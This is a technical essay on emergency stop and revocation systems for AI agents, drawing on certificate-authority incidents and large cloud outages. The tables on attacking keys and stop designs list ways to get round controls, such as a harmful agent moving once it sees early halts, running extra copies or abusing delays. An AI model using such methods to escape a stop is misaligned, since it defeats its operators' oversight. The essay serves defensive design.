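On 29 July 2024, DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, told customers that it would revoke about 83,000 of their certificates within 24 hours. The notice was genuine, and DigiCert had not been hacked.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority has to check that the applicant controls the domain. In one of DigiCert's methods, the applicant adds a random code to the domain's public records. The code sometimes had to begin with an underscore, and for about five years part of DigiCert's system left it out. The underscore matters on sites that let users create their own subdomains. Without it, a user could create a subdomain that matched the code and appear to control the whole site. No misuse came to light, but the industry's rules require authorities to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if control of the domain is in doubt.

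The recall affected about 6,800 customers, and many could not replace their certificates in a day. One of them, Alegeus, which runs payment systems for health benefit accounts, obtained a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Utah that prevented DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert then extended the deadline to 3 August for customers whose critical services were at risk.

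A fixed deadline is useful because an authority that decides case by case may spare the customers who pay it most, and because browser makers can't easily tell genuine hardship from an excuse. But this flaw, which had existed for five years without known misuse, had the same deadline as one that criminals were exploiting would have had. The industry's rules allow five days for many lesser faults, and the extension gave the customers at risk about that long. If the flaw had been more dangerous, the restraining order would have spared Alegeus's customers an outage but left them exposed to impostors.

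The harm also depended on how customers installed their certificates. A program that requests and installs its own replacement certificate could meet a 24-hour deadline in minutes. Agents could do this more easily than a hospital whose staff update each machine by hand, as long as the authority could handle thousands of requests at once.

### Certificate authorities for agents

Designers of agent identity systems are reusing this structure. In *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), each organisation uses a root key to sign the tokens its agents present to other organisations. A central registry, the Institutional Trust Anchor, records which key belongs to which organisation and handles revocation. A bank could then check another bank's payment agent without trusting that bank's internal systems.

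According to the protocol, if the registry is compromised or unreachable, nobody may be able to issue or deliver a revocation, and agents holding valid tokens can keep operating until the tokens expire. It also states that if someone steals an organisation's root key, every token they sign with it looks genuine until the registry revokes the key and other organisations learn of the revocation.

Revoking a stolen signing key also stops the organisation's legitimate agents. In a routine replacement, the old and new keys can both work for up to seven days. In an emergency there is no overlap, and services reject everything signed with the old key, including tokens issued long before the theft. Every legitimate agent must get a new token before it can work again, much as Dutch websites needed new certificates in 2011.

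Fernandez recommends keeping root keys in hardware that never releases them. DigiNotar also had such hardware. It prevents a thief from copying a key, but a thief who controls a server that is allowed to request signatures can still obtain them.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) limits the damage from a stolen key by giving each organisation its own root of trust. An agent's identifier begins with its organisation's domain name, and only that organisation's keys can be used to certify it. A thief with one company's key gains no power over another company's agents. The web lacked this protection in 2011, when browsers accepted a certificate for any site from any authority on their list, so someone using DigiNotar's keys could certify a fake Google site.

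One weakness of the scheme is that each organisation publishes its current keys and its list of revoked keys at the same web address. Someone who took over that address could add a key of their own and declare the real one revoked, which would let them both impersonate the organisation's agents and stop them. An organisation's account with its domain registrar would therefore need as much protection as Orange's account at RIPE NCC did. Separate roots also help less if most agents belong to a few large providers, since one provider's root would then cover a large share of them.

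### What an attacker can do with each key

An authority can use one key to issue certificates and another to revoke them, in which case what a thief can do depends on which key they stole.

| | Issuing key | Revocation key |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonate a legitimate agent | Yes | No |
| Halt legitimate agents | Indirectly, by making the authority untrustworthy | Yes, one at a time or all at once |
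| Keep a harmful agent running | Yes, by giving it a new identity | Yes, if the key also signs the answers to status checks |
| When the victims notice | Possibly not for weeks | Usually within minutes |
| How the authority recovers | Replaces the key and every certificate that depends on it | Replaces the key and restores or reissues the revoked certificates |

A stolen issuing key is most useful to a spy, who wants to remain unnoticed. The false Google certificate, for example, worked for weeks. A stolen revocation key suits sabotage or extortion, where the attacker benefits from obvious disruption and can choose its timing. An intruder might revoke the agents that monitor a company's network just before breaking in, or a supplier might halt a competitor's sales agent on the last day of a tender. A few well-chosen revocations could be mistaken for routine ones.

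Recovery is slower if revocation is permanent, as it is for web certificates, because each owner must then install a new certificate. An authority for agents could suspend certificates before revoking them, as TessIndex can with registry entries, and lift any suspensions an attacker had caused. But anyone who gained the power to lift suspensions could also restart a harmful agent.

### Public logs of revocations

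Secret revocations are much harder if the authority must record each revocation in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A company can then watch for entries about its own agents and challenge any it did not expect.

The Orange attack shows that such a record is valuable, but its main weakness is that it gives no warning unless someone monitors it. Analysts used archived routing authorisations to reconstruct the attack almost minute by minute. The archive also shows that somebody was changing Orange's authorisations from 09:28 UTC, nearly five hours before the main outage began. An automatic alarm on those changes could have given Orange those hours to recover its account.

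Logs can also make an emergency revocation narrower. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, designed a system in which services sign receipts for what agents do and publish them in a log. If a service's key is later revoked, the reader rejects a receipt when

t<sub>log</sub> ≥ t<sub>revoked</sub>

where t<sub>log</sub> is the time at which the log recorded the receipt and t<sub>revoked</sub> is the time from which the key no longer counts. The log's clock matters because a thief with the key can write any date on the receipt itself.

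The same rule could apply to certificates. If DigiNotar's certificates had needed a log entry to be valid, browsers could have rejected those logged from 17 June 2011, when the intruder got in, and still accepted older ones. Only about eleven weeks' worth of certificates would have needed urgent replacement. But the result depends on choosing the right date. If DigiNotar had chosen 19 July, when it noticed the problem, false certificates from 10 July would have remained valid.

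Figuera also warns that a log can leave entries out of its results. If a log holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, the reader can verify that each of the ten is genuine but cannot tell that the others exist. If a missing entry is a revocation, the service reading the log misses the order to stop the agent. Services can guard against this by downloading the whole log or consulting several independent logs, which takes more computing power and time.

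### Separate keys and independent roots

The DigiNotar breach is good evidence for using separate keys to issue and revoke certificates. An authority must be able to revoke certificates at any time, but it can often prepare new ones on a schedule. DigiNotar signed its automatic revocation lists with the issuing keys, so those keys had to be active. With a separate revocation key, the company could have kept the issuing keys switched off most of the time, and the intruder would have had fewer chances to use them.

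Separate keys help little if the same administrators or password control both. A revocation key that is always available is easier to steal, so it needs an hourly limit on revocations and a second key to exceed it. A similar limit could have contained the erasures at Stryker.

Independent roots can back one another up if more than one can vouch for the same agent. With two roots, the effect depends on whether services require approval from one or both. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of gaining full control of any given root, and that a break-in at one root doesn't make a break-in at another more likely.

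| Rule | Attacker can halt the agent | Attacker can impersonate the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One root | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two roots is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both roots must approve | 1.99% | 0.01% |

Accepting a certificate from either root suits an agent whose sudden halt would be dangerous, such as one that helps run a power grid. However, both roots must then act to stop the agent legitimately, so a harmful agent could keep running if one refused. Requiring certificates from both roots suits an agent that can move large sums of money. The advantage of two roots would be smaller in practice than in the table, since they may use the same software or cloud host. A single root can also divide its key among several holders.

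In 2011 the Dutch government bought certificates from seven suppliers, including DigiNotar, so it already had alternatives. It moved DigiD, the login system that citizens used for tax and other services, to another supplier's certificates. The vehicle registry also found a new supplier, but it still needed DigiNotar for its automatic exchanges because its partners had not switched. A backup root for agents would have the same limitation unless the services that agents deal with had agreed to accept it before an emergency.

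## Outages caused by commands sent to every machine at once

To revoke a harmful agent's access quickly, an operator needs a channel that can change every machine on a network within seconds. A faulty message on that channel reaches every machine just as fast.

Companies usually keep this fast channel separate from the one for new software, which they release in stages. The fast channel carries short pieces of data, such as a list of blocked addresses or revoked agents, which a program already on each machine reads and applies. The machines usually run the same program, so a message that crashes it on one machine is likely to crash it on all of them, including any spare machines that receive the message. The risk can seem smaller than with new software because the data installs nothing new.

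### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon, the company's security program that looks for signs of an attack on customers' computers. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released new detection rules without these stages, and customers could not delay them.

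CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a version of Falcon released in February 2024. That version added a new type of rule, which examined how programs on the same computer exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm as long as no rule used the 21st input. In CrowdStrike's tests, and in the first four rules it released, that position held a wildcard, meaning that any value would do, so Falcon never looked the value up. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value there. The fault then unfolded in four steps:

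1. A validator, a program that checks rules before release, compared the new rule with the definition. The definition listed 21 inputs, so the rule passed.
2. Customers' computers downloaded the file of rules and loaded it.
3. Falcon tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It had no check that the entry existed, so it read whatever came next in the computer's memory and treated that as the address of some data.
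4. The address was invalid. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer instead of one program.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

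Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Falcon loads early during start-up so that it can catch malware that does the same, and many computers crashed again before they could download a correction. According to GeekWire, the fix was to start a computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million computers would take more than two million hours of work. On 29 July, ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

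CrowdStrike has since added checks that the number of inputs matches and that an entry exists before Falcon reads it, as well as tests that use a specific value in every field. It also now releases new rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. The staged release is the most valuable of these changes because it limits the damage from faults that nobody thought to test for.

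### Google Cloud, June 2025

A staged software release can miss a fault if the data that triggers it arrives later. On 29 May 2025 Google added code to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google released the code region by region and saw no problems, because the code ran only for a certain kind of policy record, and none existed yet.

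On 12 June somebody added a record with some fields left blank by mistake, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control crashed when it reached the blank fields, restarted and crashed again. These details come from Google's own report, reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) by Ventrata, an affected customer.

Google had built an off switch, which it called a "red-button", into the new code. It let engineers bypass the faulty code before they had corrected it. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and finished applying it everywhere after 40, although the change they were undoing had spread in seconds.

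The restart then overloaded the database that all copies of Service Control shared, because in the largest regions many copies started at the same time. Engineers had to hold some of them back. The usual precaution is to make each machine wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure, but Service Control did not do this. According to Google's preliminary figures, in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), every region but one recovered after about two hours, and the last after three. Google's public status page also depended on the failed systems, so its first notice to customers came about an hour after the crashes began.

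### Cloudflare, November 2025

Besides storing files, Cloudflare passes visitors' requests to its customers' websites and filters out attacks. One filter scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file that lists which features of the request to consider. Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to its whole network every few minutes.

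*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a change to database permissions caused a filter's feature file to list many features more than once. The filter normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software that directs traffic stopped with an error instead of going back to the previous file. Visitors to many websites saw an error page.

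Restoring most traffic took three hours, partly because the symptoms were misleading. The permissions change had reached only part of the database, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, and service kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time, and engineers suspected an attack. Once they understood the problem, they stopped producing new files and sent out an old one through the same channel.

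Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, which returned errors during the outage. The old version kept working but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them all as bots, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page depended on another service that had failed.

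The remedies Prince listed included "more global kill switches for features". This was reasonable, because a switch that turned off the bot filter everywhere might have ended the outage much sooner.

### Cloudflare, December 2025

Seventeen days later, on 5 December, one of Cloudflare's existing kill switches caused another outage. Engineers were gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they decided to turn the tool off.

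The testing tool was a set of test rules. To turn them off, the engineers used a switch for disabling faulty rules, which sends commands to every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), they had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure.

Each rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The test rules ran through a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules, and nobody had ever applied the switch to a rule of that kind. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

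```
if rule.action is "execute":
    rule.execute.results = all_results[rule.execute.position]
```

Running an "execute" rule normally creates a record, `rule.execute`, which stores the position of the results from the second set of rules. The code above then copies those results into the record. The kill switch skipped the rule, as intended, so the record was never created. But the rule's action was still "execute", so the condition on the first line was true, and the program tried to read the position from the missing record. This caused an error, and the visitor received an error page instead of the website. Checking that the record existed would have prevented this.

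The fault had been in the code for many years. It affected customers who still used the old traffic software with Cloudflare's standard security rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. The command went out at 08:47 UTC, and the engineers had reversed it everywhere by 09:12.

The engineers did not need to use the fast channel. The testing tool was not harming customers, so they could have turned it off on a few servers first. They had rolled out the change that looked risky in stages, but sent this one, which looked harmless, to every server at once.

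The new traffic software handled the same command without an error, which Cloudflare attributes to its being written in Rust, a programming language that catches this kind of mistake before a program runs. But the new software had returned errors in November, because its code stopped the program when the file was too large. Running two versions limited the damage on both days, though a company that does so permanently has to maintain and test both. Cloudflare has since completed changes that it says would have prevented both outages.

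### Outages in 2026

Faulty commands are only one cause of large outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also includes outages caused by drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Middle East, a cooling failure in the United States and a power failure in London.

The Cloudflare outage of 20 February is the 2026 case most like a stop order with the wrong scope. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks. When a customer wants to remove a block, Cloudflare withdraws the announcement. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a new automatic task was supposed to find blocks awaiting deletion and remove them. The task left one value in its request empty, so the system returned every customer's blocks, and the task began deleting them all.

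The task worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. At that rate, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours. Restoring the blocks took over four hours. Many customers could announce their own blocks again through the control panel, but for about 300 blocks the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to restore those settings. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that would halt changes that spread too fast or too widely.

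Microsoft had a smaller outage of this kind in July. The accidental removal of routes from its network equipment disrupted its cloud services for five hours, according to *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026).

The Google outage of 27 February affected AI agents directly. A configuration change caused the safety filter used by all of Google's Gemini models to fail on certain requests. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers received errors for nearly two hours, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity. The failure also disrupted products built on Gemini, including Google's own customer-support agent (Google Cloud, *Service Health*, 2026). The errors suggest that Google's system refused requests it could not filter. Refusing them is safer than letting them through unfiltered, but it made the filter a single point of failure for every model that relied on it.

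Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, traces Microsoft's outage of 12 November, which lasted more than a day, to a software change that the company had begun rolling out in July, rather than to a sudden command. The change contained a bug that caused no trouble for more than three months, until heavier traffic coincided with a shortage of servers. More than 80% of the servers in a key network gateway then stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because they used less powerful machines, on which the bug was milder.

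Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reports that chlorine injured 15 guests at a German theme park hotel after the Microsoft outage blocked chlorine alerts.

### Emergency code that nobody has tested

Several of these faults were present long before anything triggered them.

| Outage | How long the flaw had existed | What triggered it | Main recovery |
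|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Nearly 5 months | The first rule to use the 21st input | About 99% of computers within 10 days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 weeks | A policy record with blank fields | 2 to 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Many years | The first use of the switch on an "execute" rule | 25 minutes |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | More than 3 months | Heavy traffic with too few servers | More than a day |

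Emergency code may not run for years, so it misses the testing that ordinary code gets through regular use. Its first real use is also likely to come under unusual conditions, since that is when people need it. Past success is weak evidence that it will work again if the next emergency differs from the earlier ones. Cloudflare's engineers had good reason to trust their switch because it had worked on other kinds of rule, but that did not show it would work on this one.

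The same problem affects emergency equipment. On 20 October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the power to one of Google's data centres in London. Batteries could run the site for about five minutes, which should have been long enough for the generators to start. But staff had opened a switch to disconnect a second power line for repairs, and the generators' controller measured the voltage on the outer side of that switch. It detected a working supply that was not reaching the building, so it never started the generators.

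A backup controller made the same mistake because it had identical instructions and read the same sensors. When staff tried to switch remotely to another power line, the controller blocked them for the same reason. Google Cloud has since corrected the controller and has staff at the site practise the emergency procedure twice per shift.

Drills find faults like these only if they cover the unusual cases. Cloudflare names four kinds of rule action and had two versions of its traffic software, so eight tests on a small group of servers, one for each combination, would probably have exposed the December fault. The London generators would have had to be tested with one power line disconnected.

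### What carries over to AI agents

A stop order for agents would travel through a similar channel, and the program that reads it could fail in the same ways. Suppose a gateway checks a list of halted agents before passing on each request. If a malformed entry makes the list unreadable, a gateway that fails closed blocks every agent behind it, including any helping with the emergency, while one that fails open lets the harmful agent keep running.

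A blank entry in a shutdown order could match every agent, as the empty value did at Cloudflare in February. A safer system rejects blank orders and requires a separate command to halt all agents. It should also show the sender how many agents an order would stop. If an order meant for one agent shows a count of 4,000, the sender can catch the mistake before any agent stops.

The tools for reversing a stop should not depend on the systems it halts. Google could not use its status page during the 2025 outage, and Cloudflare's customers could not reach their settings. OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. Operators should also restart agents gradually, because restarting thousands at once could overload the model or database they share, as happened when Service Control restarted.

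These outages are an imperfect guide to what happens when an AI agent is shut down. Of the outages in 2024 and 2025, only Cloudflare's in December began with a command to switch something off. The others began with faulty updates to systems that had to keep working afterwards, and keeping a system working through an update is harder than stopping it. To halt a hosted agent, the provider only has to refuse its requests, and it doesn't matter if the agent's program crashes. The danger is that the command will also disrupt everything else that uses the same gateway or model.

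Repairs should also be easier for hosted agents than they were for CrowdStrike's customers, because the provider can correct a mistaken stop on its own servers. But if an agent runs on a customer's computer or controls a robot, and the stop order changes software on that machine, a faulty order might leave the machine unable to receive a correction. Somebody would then have to repair it in person, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage.

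These cases also can't show how often emergency switches fail, because companies publish detailed reports about large outages but seldom mention a switch that worked. An operator could measure the reliability of its own switch by regularly using the real channel to halt harmless test agents, at least one for each kind of agent and each software version. The test agents would need unfinished work, such as a dummy order waiting in a queue, because otherwise the drill would show only that an idle agent can stop.

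## Speed against staged rollout in an emergency

Testing a stop order on a few machines first is worthwhile only if a faulty order would do more harm than the agents would do during the test.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose an operator can either send a stop order to every machine immediately or test it first on a small share of them. Let p be the chance that the order is faulty, D the damage a faulty order does to each machine, H the harm each machine suffers per hour of delay, and T the hours of testing.

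Sending the order immediately costs an average of pD per machine. Testing first costs HT per machine, because the harm goes on in the meantime, but a fault then damages only the test machines. Ignoring that small loss and the time it takes to repair a faulty order, testing costs less when

HT < pD

If 1 in 1,000 shutdown orders is faulty and each faulty order costs $500 per machine in repairs and lost work, the expected loss, pD, is $0.50 per machine. The longest test worth running is then 0.50/H hours.

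| Invented example | H | Longest test worth running |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that nobody is known to have exploited | $0.001 | 500 hours, or about three weeks |
| Agents that slowly run up customers' bills | $0.10 | 5 hours |
| An attack that takes over a tenth of the machines every hour, at $1,000 each | $100 | 18 seconds |

H is an average over all the machines that would receive the order, including those the attacker hasn't touched. DigiCert's missing underscore had no known misuse in five years, so it belongs near the top of the table, yet the industry's rules gave customers 24 hours to replace their certificates.

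In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) worked out a similar rule for security patches, but with probabilities that change over time. The chance that a patch will turn out to be bad falls as other people try it, while the chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw. Under this rule, an administrator should install the patch once the expected cost of installing it is no higher than the expected cost of going without it. They noted, partly as a joke, that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, since somebody has to go first.

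They also checked 112 patches for flaws catalogued between 1999 and 2001, and found that the makers had revised or withdrawn 20 of them (18%). At that rate, pD would be about $90 instead of $0.50, and a test could run almost 180 times as long. But a revised patch may not have crashed anything, so $500 is probably too high a cost for most of those faults.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats H as constant, but H grows when an attack spreads. Suppose an attack holds 100 of a million machines, doubles every 10 minutes and costs $1,000 for each machine it takes. Sending the order to all million machines immediately has an expected cost of $500,000, the same as losing 500 more machines. The attack will take about 26 minutes to reach that many, so a 20-minute test is worthwhile. After an hour, the attack holds 6,400 machines and takes another 500 in just over a minute, so an operator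 who has spent that hour discussing whether to test can no longer justify the test.

Some faults also appear too late for a short test to catch. Among the 20 bad patches, the median time before anyone announced the problem was 17.5 days, and the shortest was one day. If a test catches only a share c of faults, the condition becomes HT < cpD. For Google's outage of June 2025, c was zero because the faulty code never ran during the staged release.

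A test can also pass because the test machines received a different order from the rest. A useful test therefore takes its sample from the same list that the full run will use. In April 2022 Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira, wanted to delete an old app from its customers' sites. Atlassian (2022) reports that engineers first ran the deletion program on 30 sites, and it worked. For those 30, the team requesting the deletion had supplied the app's identifiers, but for the next batch it supplied the sites' identifiers. The program accepted either kind without a warning and deleted 883 whole sites in 23 minutes.

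An average loss doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. With a million machines, the example's $0.50 per machine represents a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $500 million. A company that could not survive that loss should pay more than the average to avoid it. The same applies to irreversible harm from delay, such as the theft of medical records.

Finally, testing finds only orders that malfunction. An order that cleanly stops an innocent agent will pass every test.

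### How Cloudflare changed its rollouts

Two weeks after its December 2025 outage, Cloudflare published a plan to prevent a single change from taking down its network. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a "Code Orange" takes priority over all other work, and the company had declared only one before. It called this one "Fail Small" and reported in spring 2026 that it had finished the work.

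Until then, Cloudflare had released software in stages. But it had sent configuration changes, which alter the software's settings, through a system called Quicksilver that reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that this speed was often useful but "rarely necessary".

Cloudflare releases software gradually, typically to its own employees first, then to free customers and then to paying ones. The team responsible decides in advance which measurements count as healthy, how fast the release should widen and what to do if it fails. If the measurements worsen, the system automatically restores the previous version. A new tool, Snapstone, packages configuration changes and releases them the same way, including data files like the one behind the November outage and control flags like the one behind the December outage.

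Each stage must last long enough for monitoring to detect a fault. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes a check on the share of requests that ended in an error over the past 10 minutes, with an example limit of 0.1%. With steady traffic and no earlier errors, a change that made every request fail would cross that limit after 0.6 seconds, plus the time needed to collect the data. A change that broke 1 request in 500 would take five minutes. According to Cloudflare, the faulty command in the December outage reached every server within a minute, and the automatic alert came two minutes after that. A first stage of five minutes would probably have caught the fault.

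Staged releases could also leave an urgent stop order stuck behind a colleague's broken change. Cloudflare says that when a stage fails, the halt blocks other configuration changes until somebody finds the cause. Stop orders therefore need their own queue.

Cloudflare says its internal changes now roll out gradually "in most cases", but doesn't list the exceptions. The wording suggests two gaps. Customers' own settings, such as a new security rule, aren't internal changes, so they presumably still spread within seconds. Teams also bring a type of configuration into Snapstone when they recognise it as dangerous, which leaves out any type whose danger nobody has recognised. Cloudflare doesn't say whether engineers can still send an urgent change everywhere at once.

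Cloudflare's "break glass" procedures let certain employees give themselves extra powers for urgent repairs. The procedures had covered only a handful of people and a limited set of tools, and in both outages Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026. Wider access makes repairs faster but also gives an impostor more employees to deceive, as happened at Twitter.

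If a server receives a configuration it can't read, it now keeps using the last one that worked. This change would have prevented the November outage. It works better for a bot filter than for a list of halted agents, because a gateway still using yesterday's list will let through an agent halted today.

The programme caused an outage of its own in February 2026, when an automatic task began deleting customers' address blocks. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the task was meant to replace a risky manual job. According to Tuber and Trumic, Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take but not a task that acted without a customer's request.

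Staging every change also takes months to set up and slows each release afterwards. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, thinks staging every change makes little sense for smaller companies. The rule supports that view for a company whose faulty order could damage only 20 machines, because the expected loss in the example would be $10.

### Designs that make the choice easier

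Several designs let an operator lower p, D or H, so that a fast order carries less risk or a slow one does less harm.

**Pausing before deleting** lowers D. If reversing a wrongful pause costs $1 per machine, pD falls from $0.50 to $0.001. With H at $0.10, the longest test worth running drops from five hours to 36 seconds, so the operator might as well pause every machine immediately and investigate afterwards.

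Atlassian's program could either mark a site for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently. Engineers ran it in the permanent mode by mistake, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. The company had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but it had no quick way to restore hundreds of sites at once. Some of the 775 affected customers waited up to 14 days. The deletion had also removed some customers' contact details, so they could not file support requests in the usual way.

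Atlassian then promised that nobody could delete customer data without first marking it for deletion. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) said it had reduced the number of services able to delete anything and was adding a delay before deleting a site.

**Limits on scope** reduce the number of machines that one faulty order can damage. In February 2017, an Amazon employee following an established procedure mistyped part of a command and removed too many servers from S3, Amazon's file storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) says Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity. After another outage in October 2025, Amazon said it planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove after failed health checks (quoted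 in InfoQ, 2025).

A narrow order also needs less testing. Suppose a harmful agent causes $100,000 of damage an hour, and sending an untested order to a million gateways would cause $500,000 of damage on average. Avoiding that damage would justify up to five hours of testing. If the agent uses only 200 gateways, an untested order to those alone would cause $100 of damage on average, so testing it for more than 3.6 seconds would cost more than it saves.

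Rehearsing stop orders lowers p, the chance that an order fails. An operator can prepare an order in advance, leaving only the agent's identifier to fill in, and use the same order in drills. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 order in 1,000 fails, the operator needs about 3,000 consecutive successful runs. Hourly automatic drills would reach that number in 125 days, while annual exercises would take 3,000 years. Staff still need occasional exercises, because automatic drills don't test whether they can find the right command at night.

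**Automatic reversal** limits how long a faulty shutdown order does damage. A successful shutdown looks much like a failure, because requests fail and traffic drops, so the health check that triggers it should measure only the agents that the order did not name.

**Stages measured in seconds** keep T small. An operator could send an order to 1% of the gateways, wait 30 seconds, send it to 10%, wait another 30 seconds and then send it to the rest. This adds a minute and would catch an order that crashes the gateway, provided the measurements arrive in time. It would miss most slower faults. If the first 1% includes the gateways that the harmful agent is using, this first stage may end most of the harm.

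**Local delay** lets the people who run a machine postpone a stop when they know something the sender doesn't. A hospital might finish a transfer of patient records before its agent halts. CrowdStrike gave its customers a similar choice after the 2024 outage. But people may also use the delay just because they are busy. Beattie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which break-ins through a known flaw peaked long after the patch came out, because most sites were slow to install it.

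### How an attacker could exploit these designs

| Design | Possible attack | Partial defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing before deleting | Persuade support staff to lift the pause | Require a second person to approve a restart |
| Limits on scope | Run more copies of an agent than one order can stop | Let two people raise the limit together |
| Rehearsed commands | Label a real stop order as a drill, so that staff ignore the alarm | Build drill orders so that they work only on test agents |
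| Automatic reversal | Cause errors in other agents during the stop, so that the system cancels it | Restore the other agents but keep the named one halted |
| Stages in seconds | Watch for the first agents to halt, then move the others | Start with the most dangerous agents |
| Local delay | Take over a local account and postpone the stop | Allow one short delay that nobody can renew |

A delay controlled by the local operator is the easiest to exploit, since a harmful agent may already have that operator's access. It should be available only for machines where a sudden halt could injure someone, and the stop should take effect by default when the delay runs out.

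Limits on scope are a problem when agents can copy themselves. A limit of 50 stops an hour would have saved most of Stryker's devices, but OpenAI would have needed a full day under that limit to halt the roughly 1,200 agents in its July test. If harmful copies made up most of the agents running, a minimum-capacity rule like Amazon's could protect the attacker by preventing the tool from stopping enough of them. A better limit for agents would apply to deletions but not to pauses.

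### Restarting

A stop that takes seconds can take hours to undo, and the operator should count those hours as part of D. The command Amazon mistyped in 2017 ran at 9:37 a.m., and S3 was not back to normal until 1:54 p.m. Two of S3's systems needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since. The system that assigns space to new files also could not recover until the one that tracks existing files was working. Drills should therefore include the restart.

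A restart can also cause a surge like the one that overloaded Google's database in June 2025. Suppose 100,000 halted agents each try to sign in every 10 seconds to a service that can handle 500 sign-ins a second. The service receives 10,000 requests a second, 20 times what it can handle. Many requests time out, and the agents that sent them try again, which keeps the service overloaded. If each agent waits a random time of up to 10 minutes before its first attempt, the service receives about 167 requests a second and can admit them all.

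Amazon's outage of October 2025, which began when a database called DynamoDB failed, shows how long such a surge can last. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the database itself was in trouble for just under three hours of an outage that lasted more than 14. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* notes that problems with EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers, got worse after the database came back.

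EC2's management system needed the database to renew its leases on the physical servers. A lease is a permission that lapses after a fixed time unless renewed. Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage* describes how thousands of leases had expired by the time the database returned. The management system tried to renew them all and built up such a backlog that it stopped making progress. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart many of the machines running the system. Amazon has since made plans to limit incoming work based on queue length.

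A stop authority for agents could use the same remedy, admitting new agents only while the queue is short. It should first admit the agents that other agents depend on, such as those that watch for intruders, and then a small mixed group of ordinary ones. Releasing agents in stages also tests whether the original danger is gone, because a harmful agent the operator missed would resume among a few hundred others instead of 100,000.

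Restarted agents may also hold outdated instructions. The purchasing agent might still have its order for 200 chairs in the queue, even though an employee bought the chairs by phone during the stop. Before continuing, each agent should check whether its unfinished work is still wanted. These checks lengthen the restart, so a one-minute pause could lose a company an hour of work, which gives attackers a reason to cause false alarms. Operators can reduce that incentive by letting agents skip the check if they were idle when the stop arrived.

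## When the stopping authority cannot be reached

Suppose a gateway checks with a stop authority before passing on each of an agent's requests, and the authority doesn't reply. It may have crashed, or somebody may be blocking its messages to keep a harmful agent running. The gateway cannot tell which, because no reply arrives in either case. If it fails open, passing requests on without a reply, anyone who can block messages can defeat a stop. If it fails closed, refusing requests until it gets a reply, an outage at the authority halts every agent.

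### Why browsers ignored missing answers

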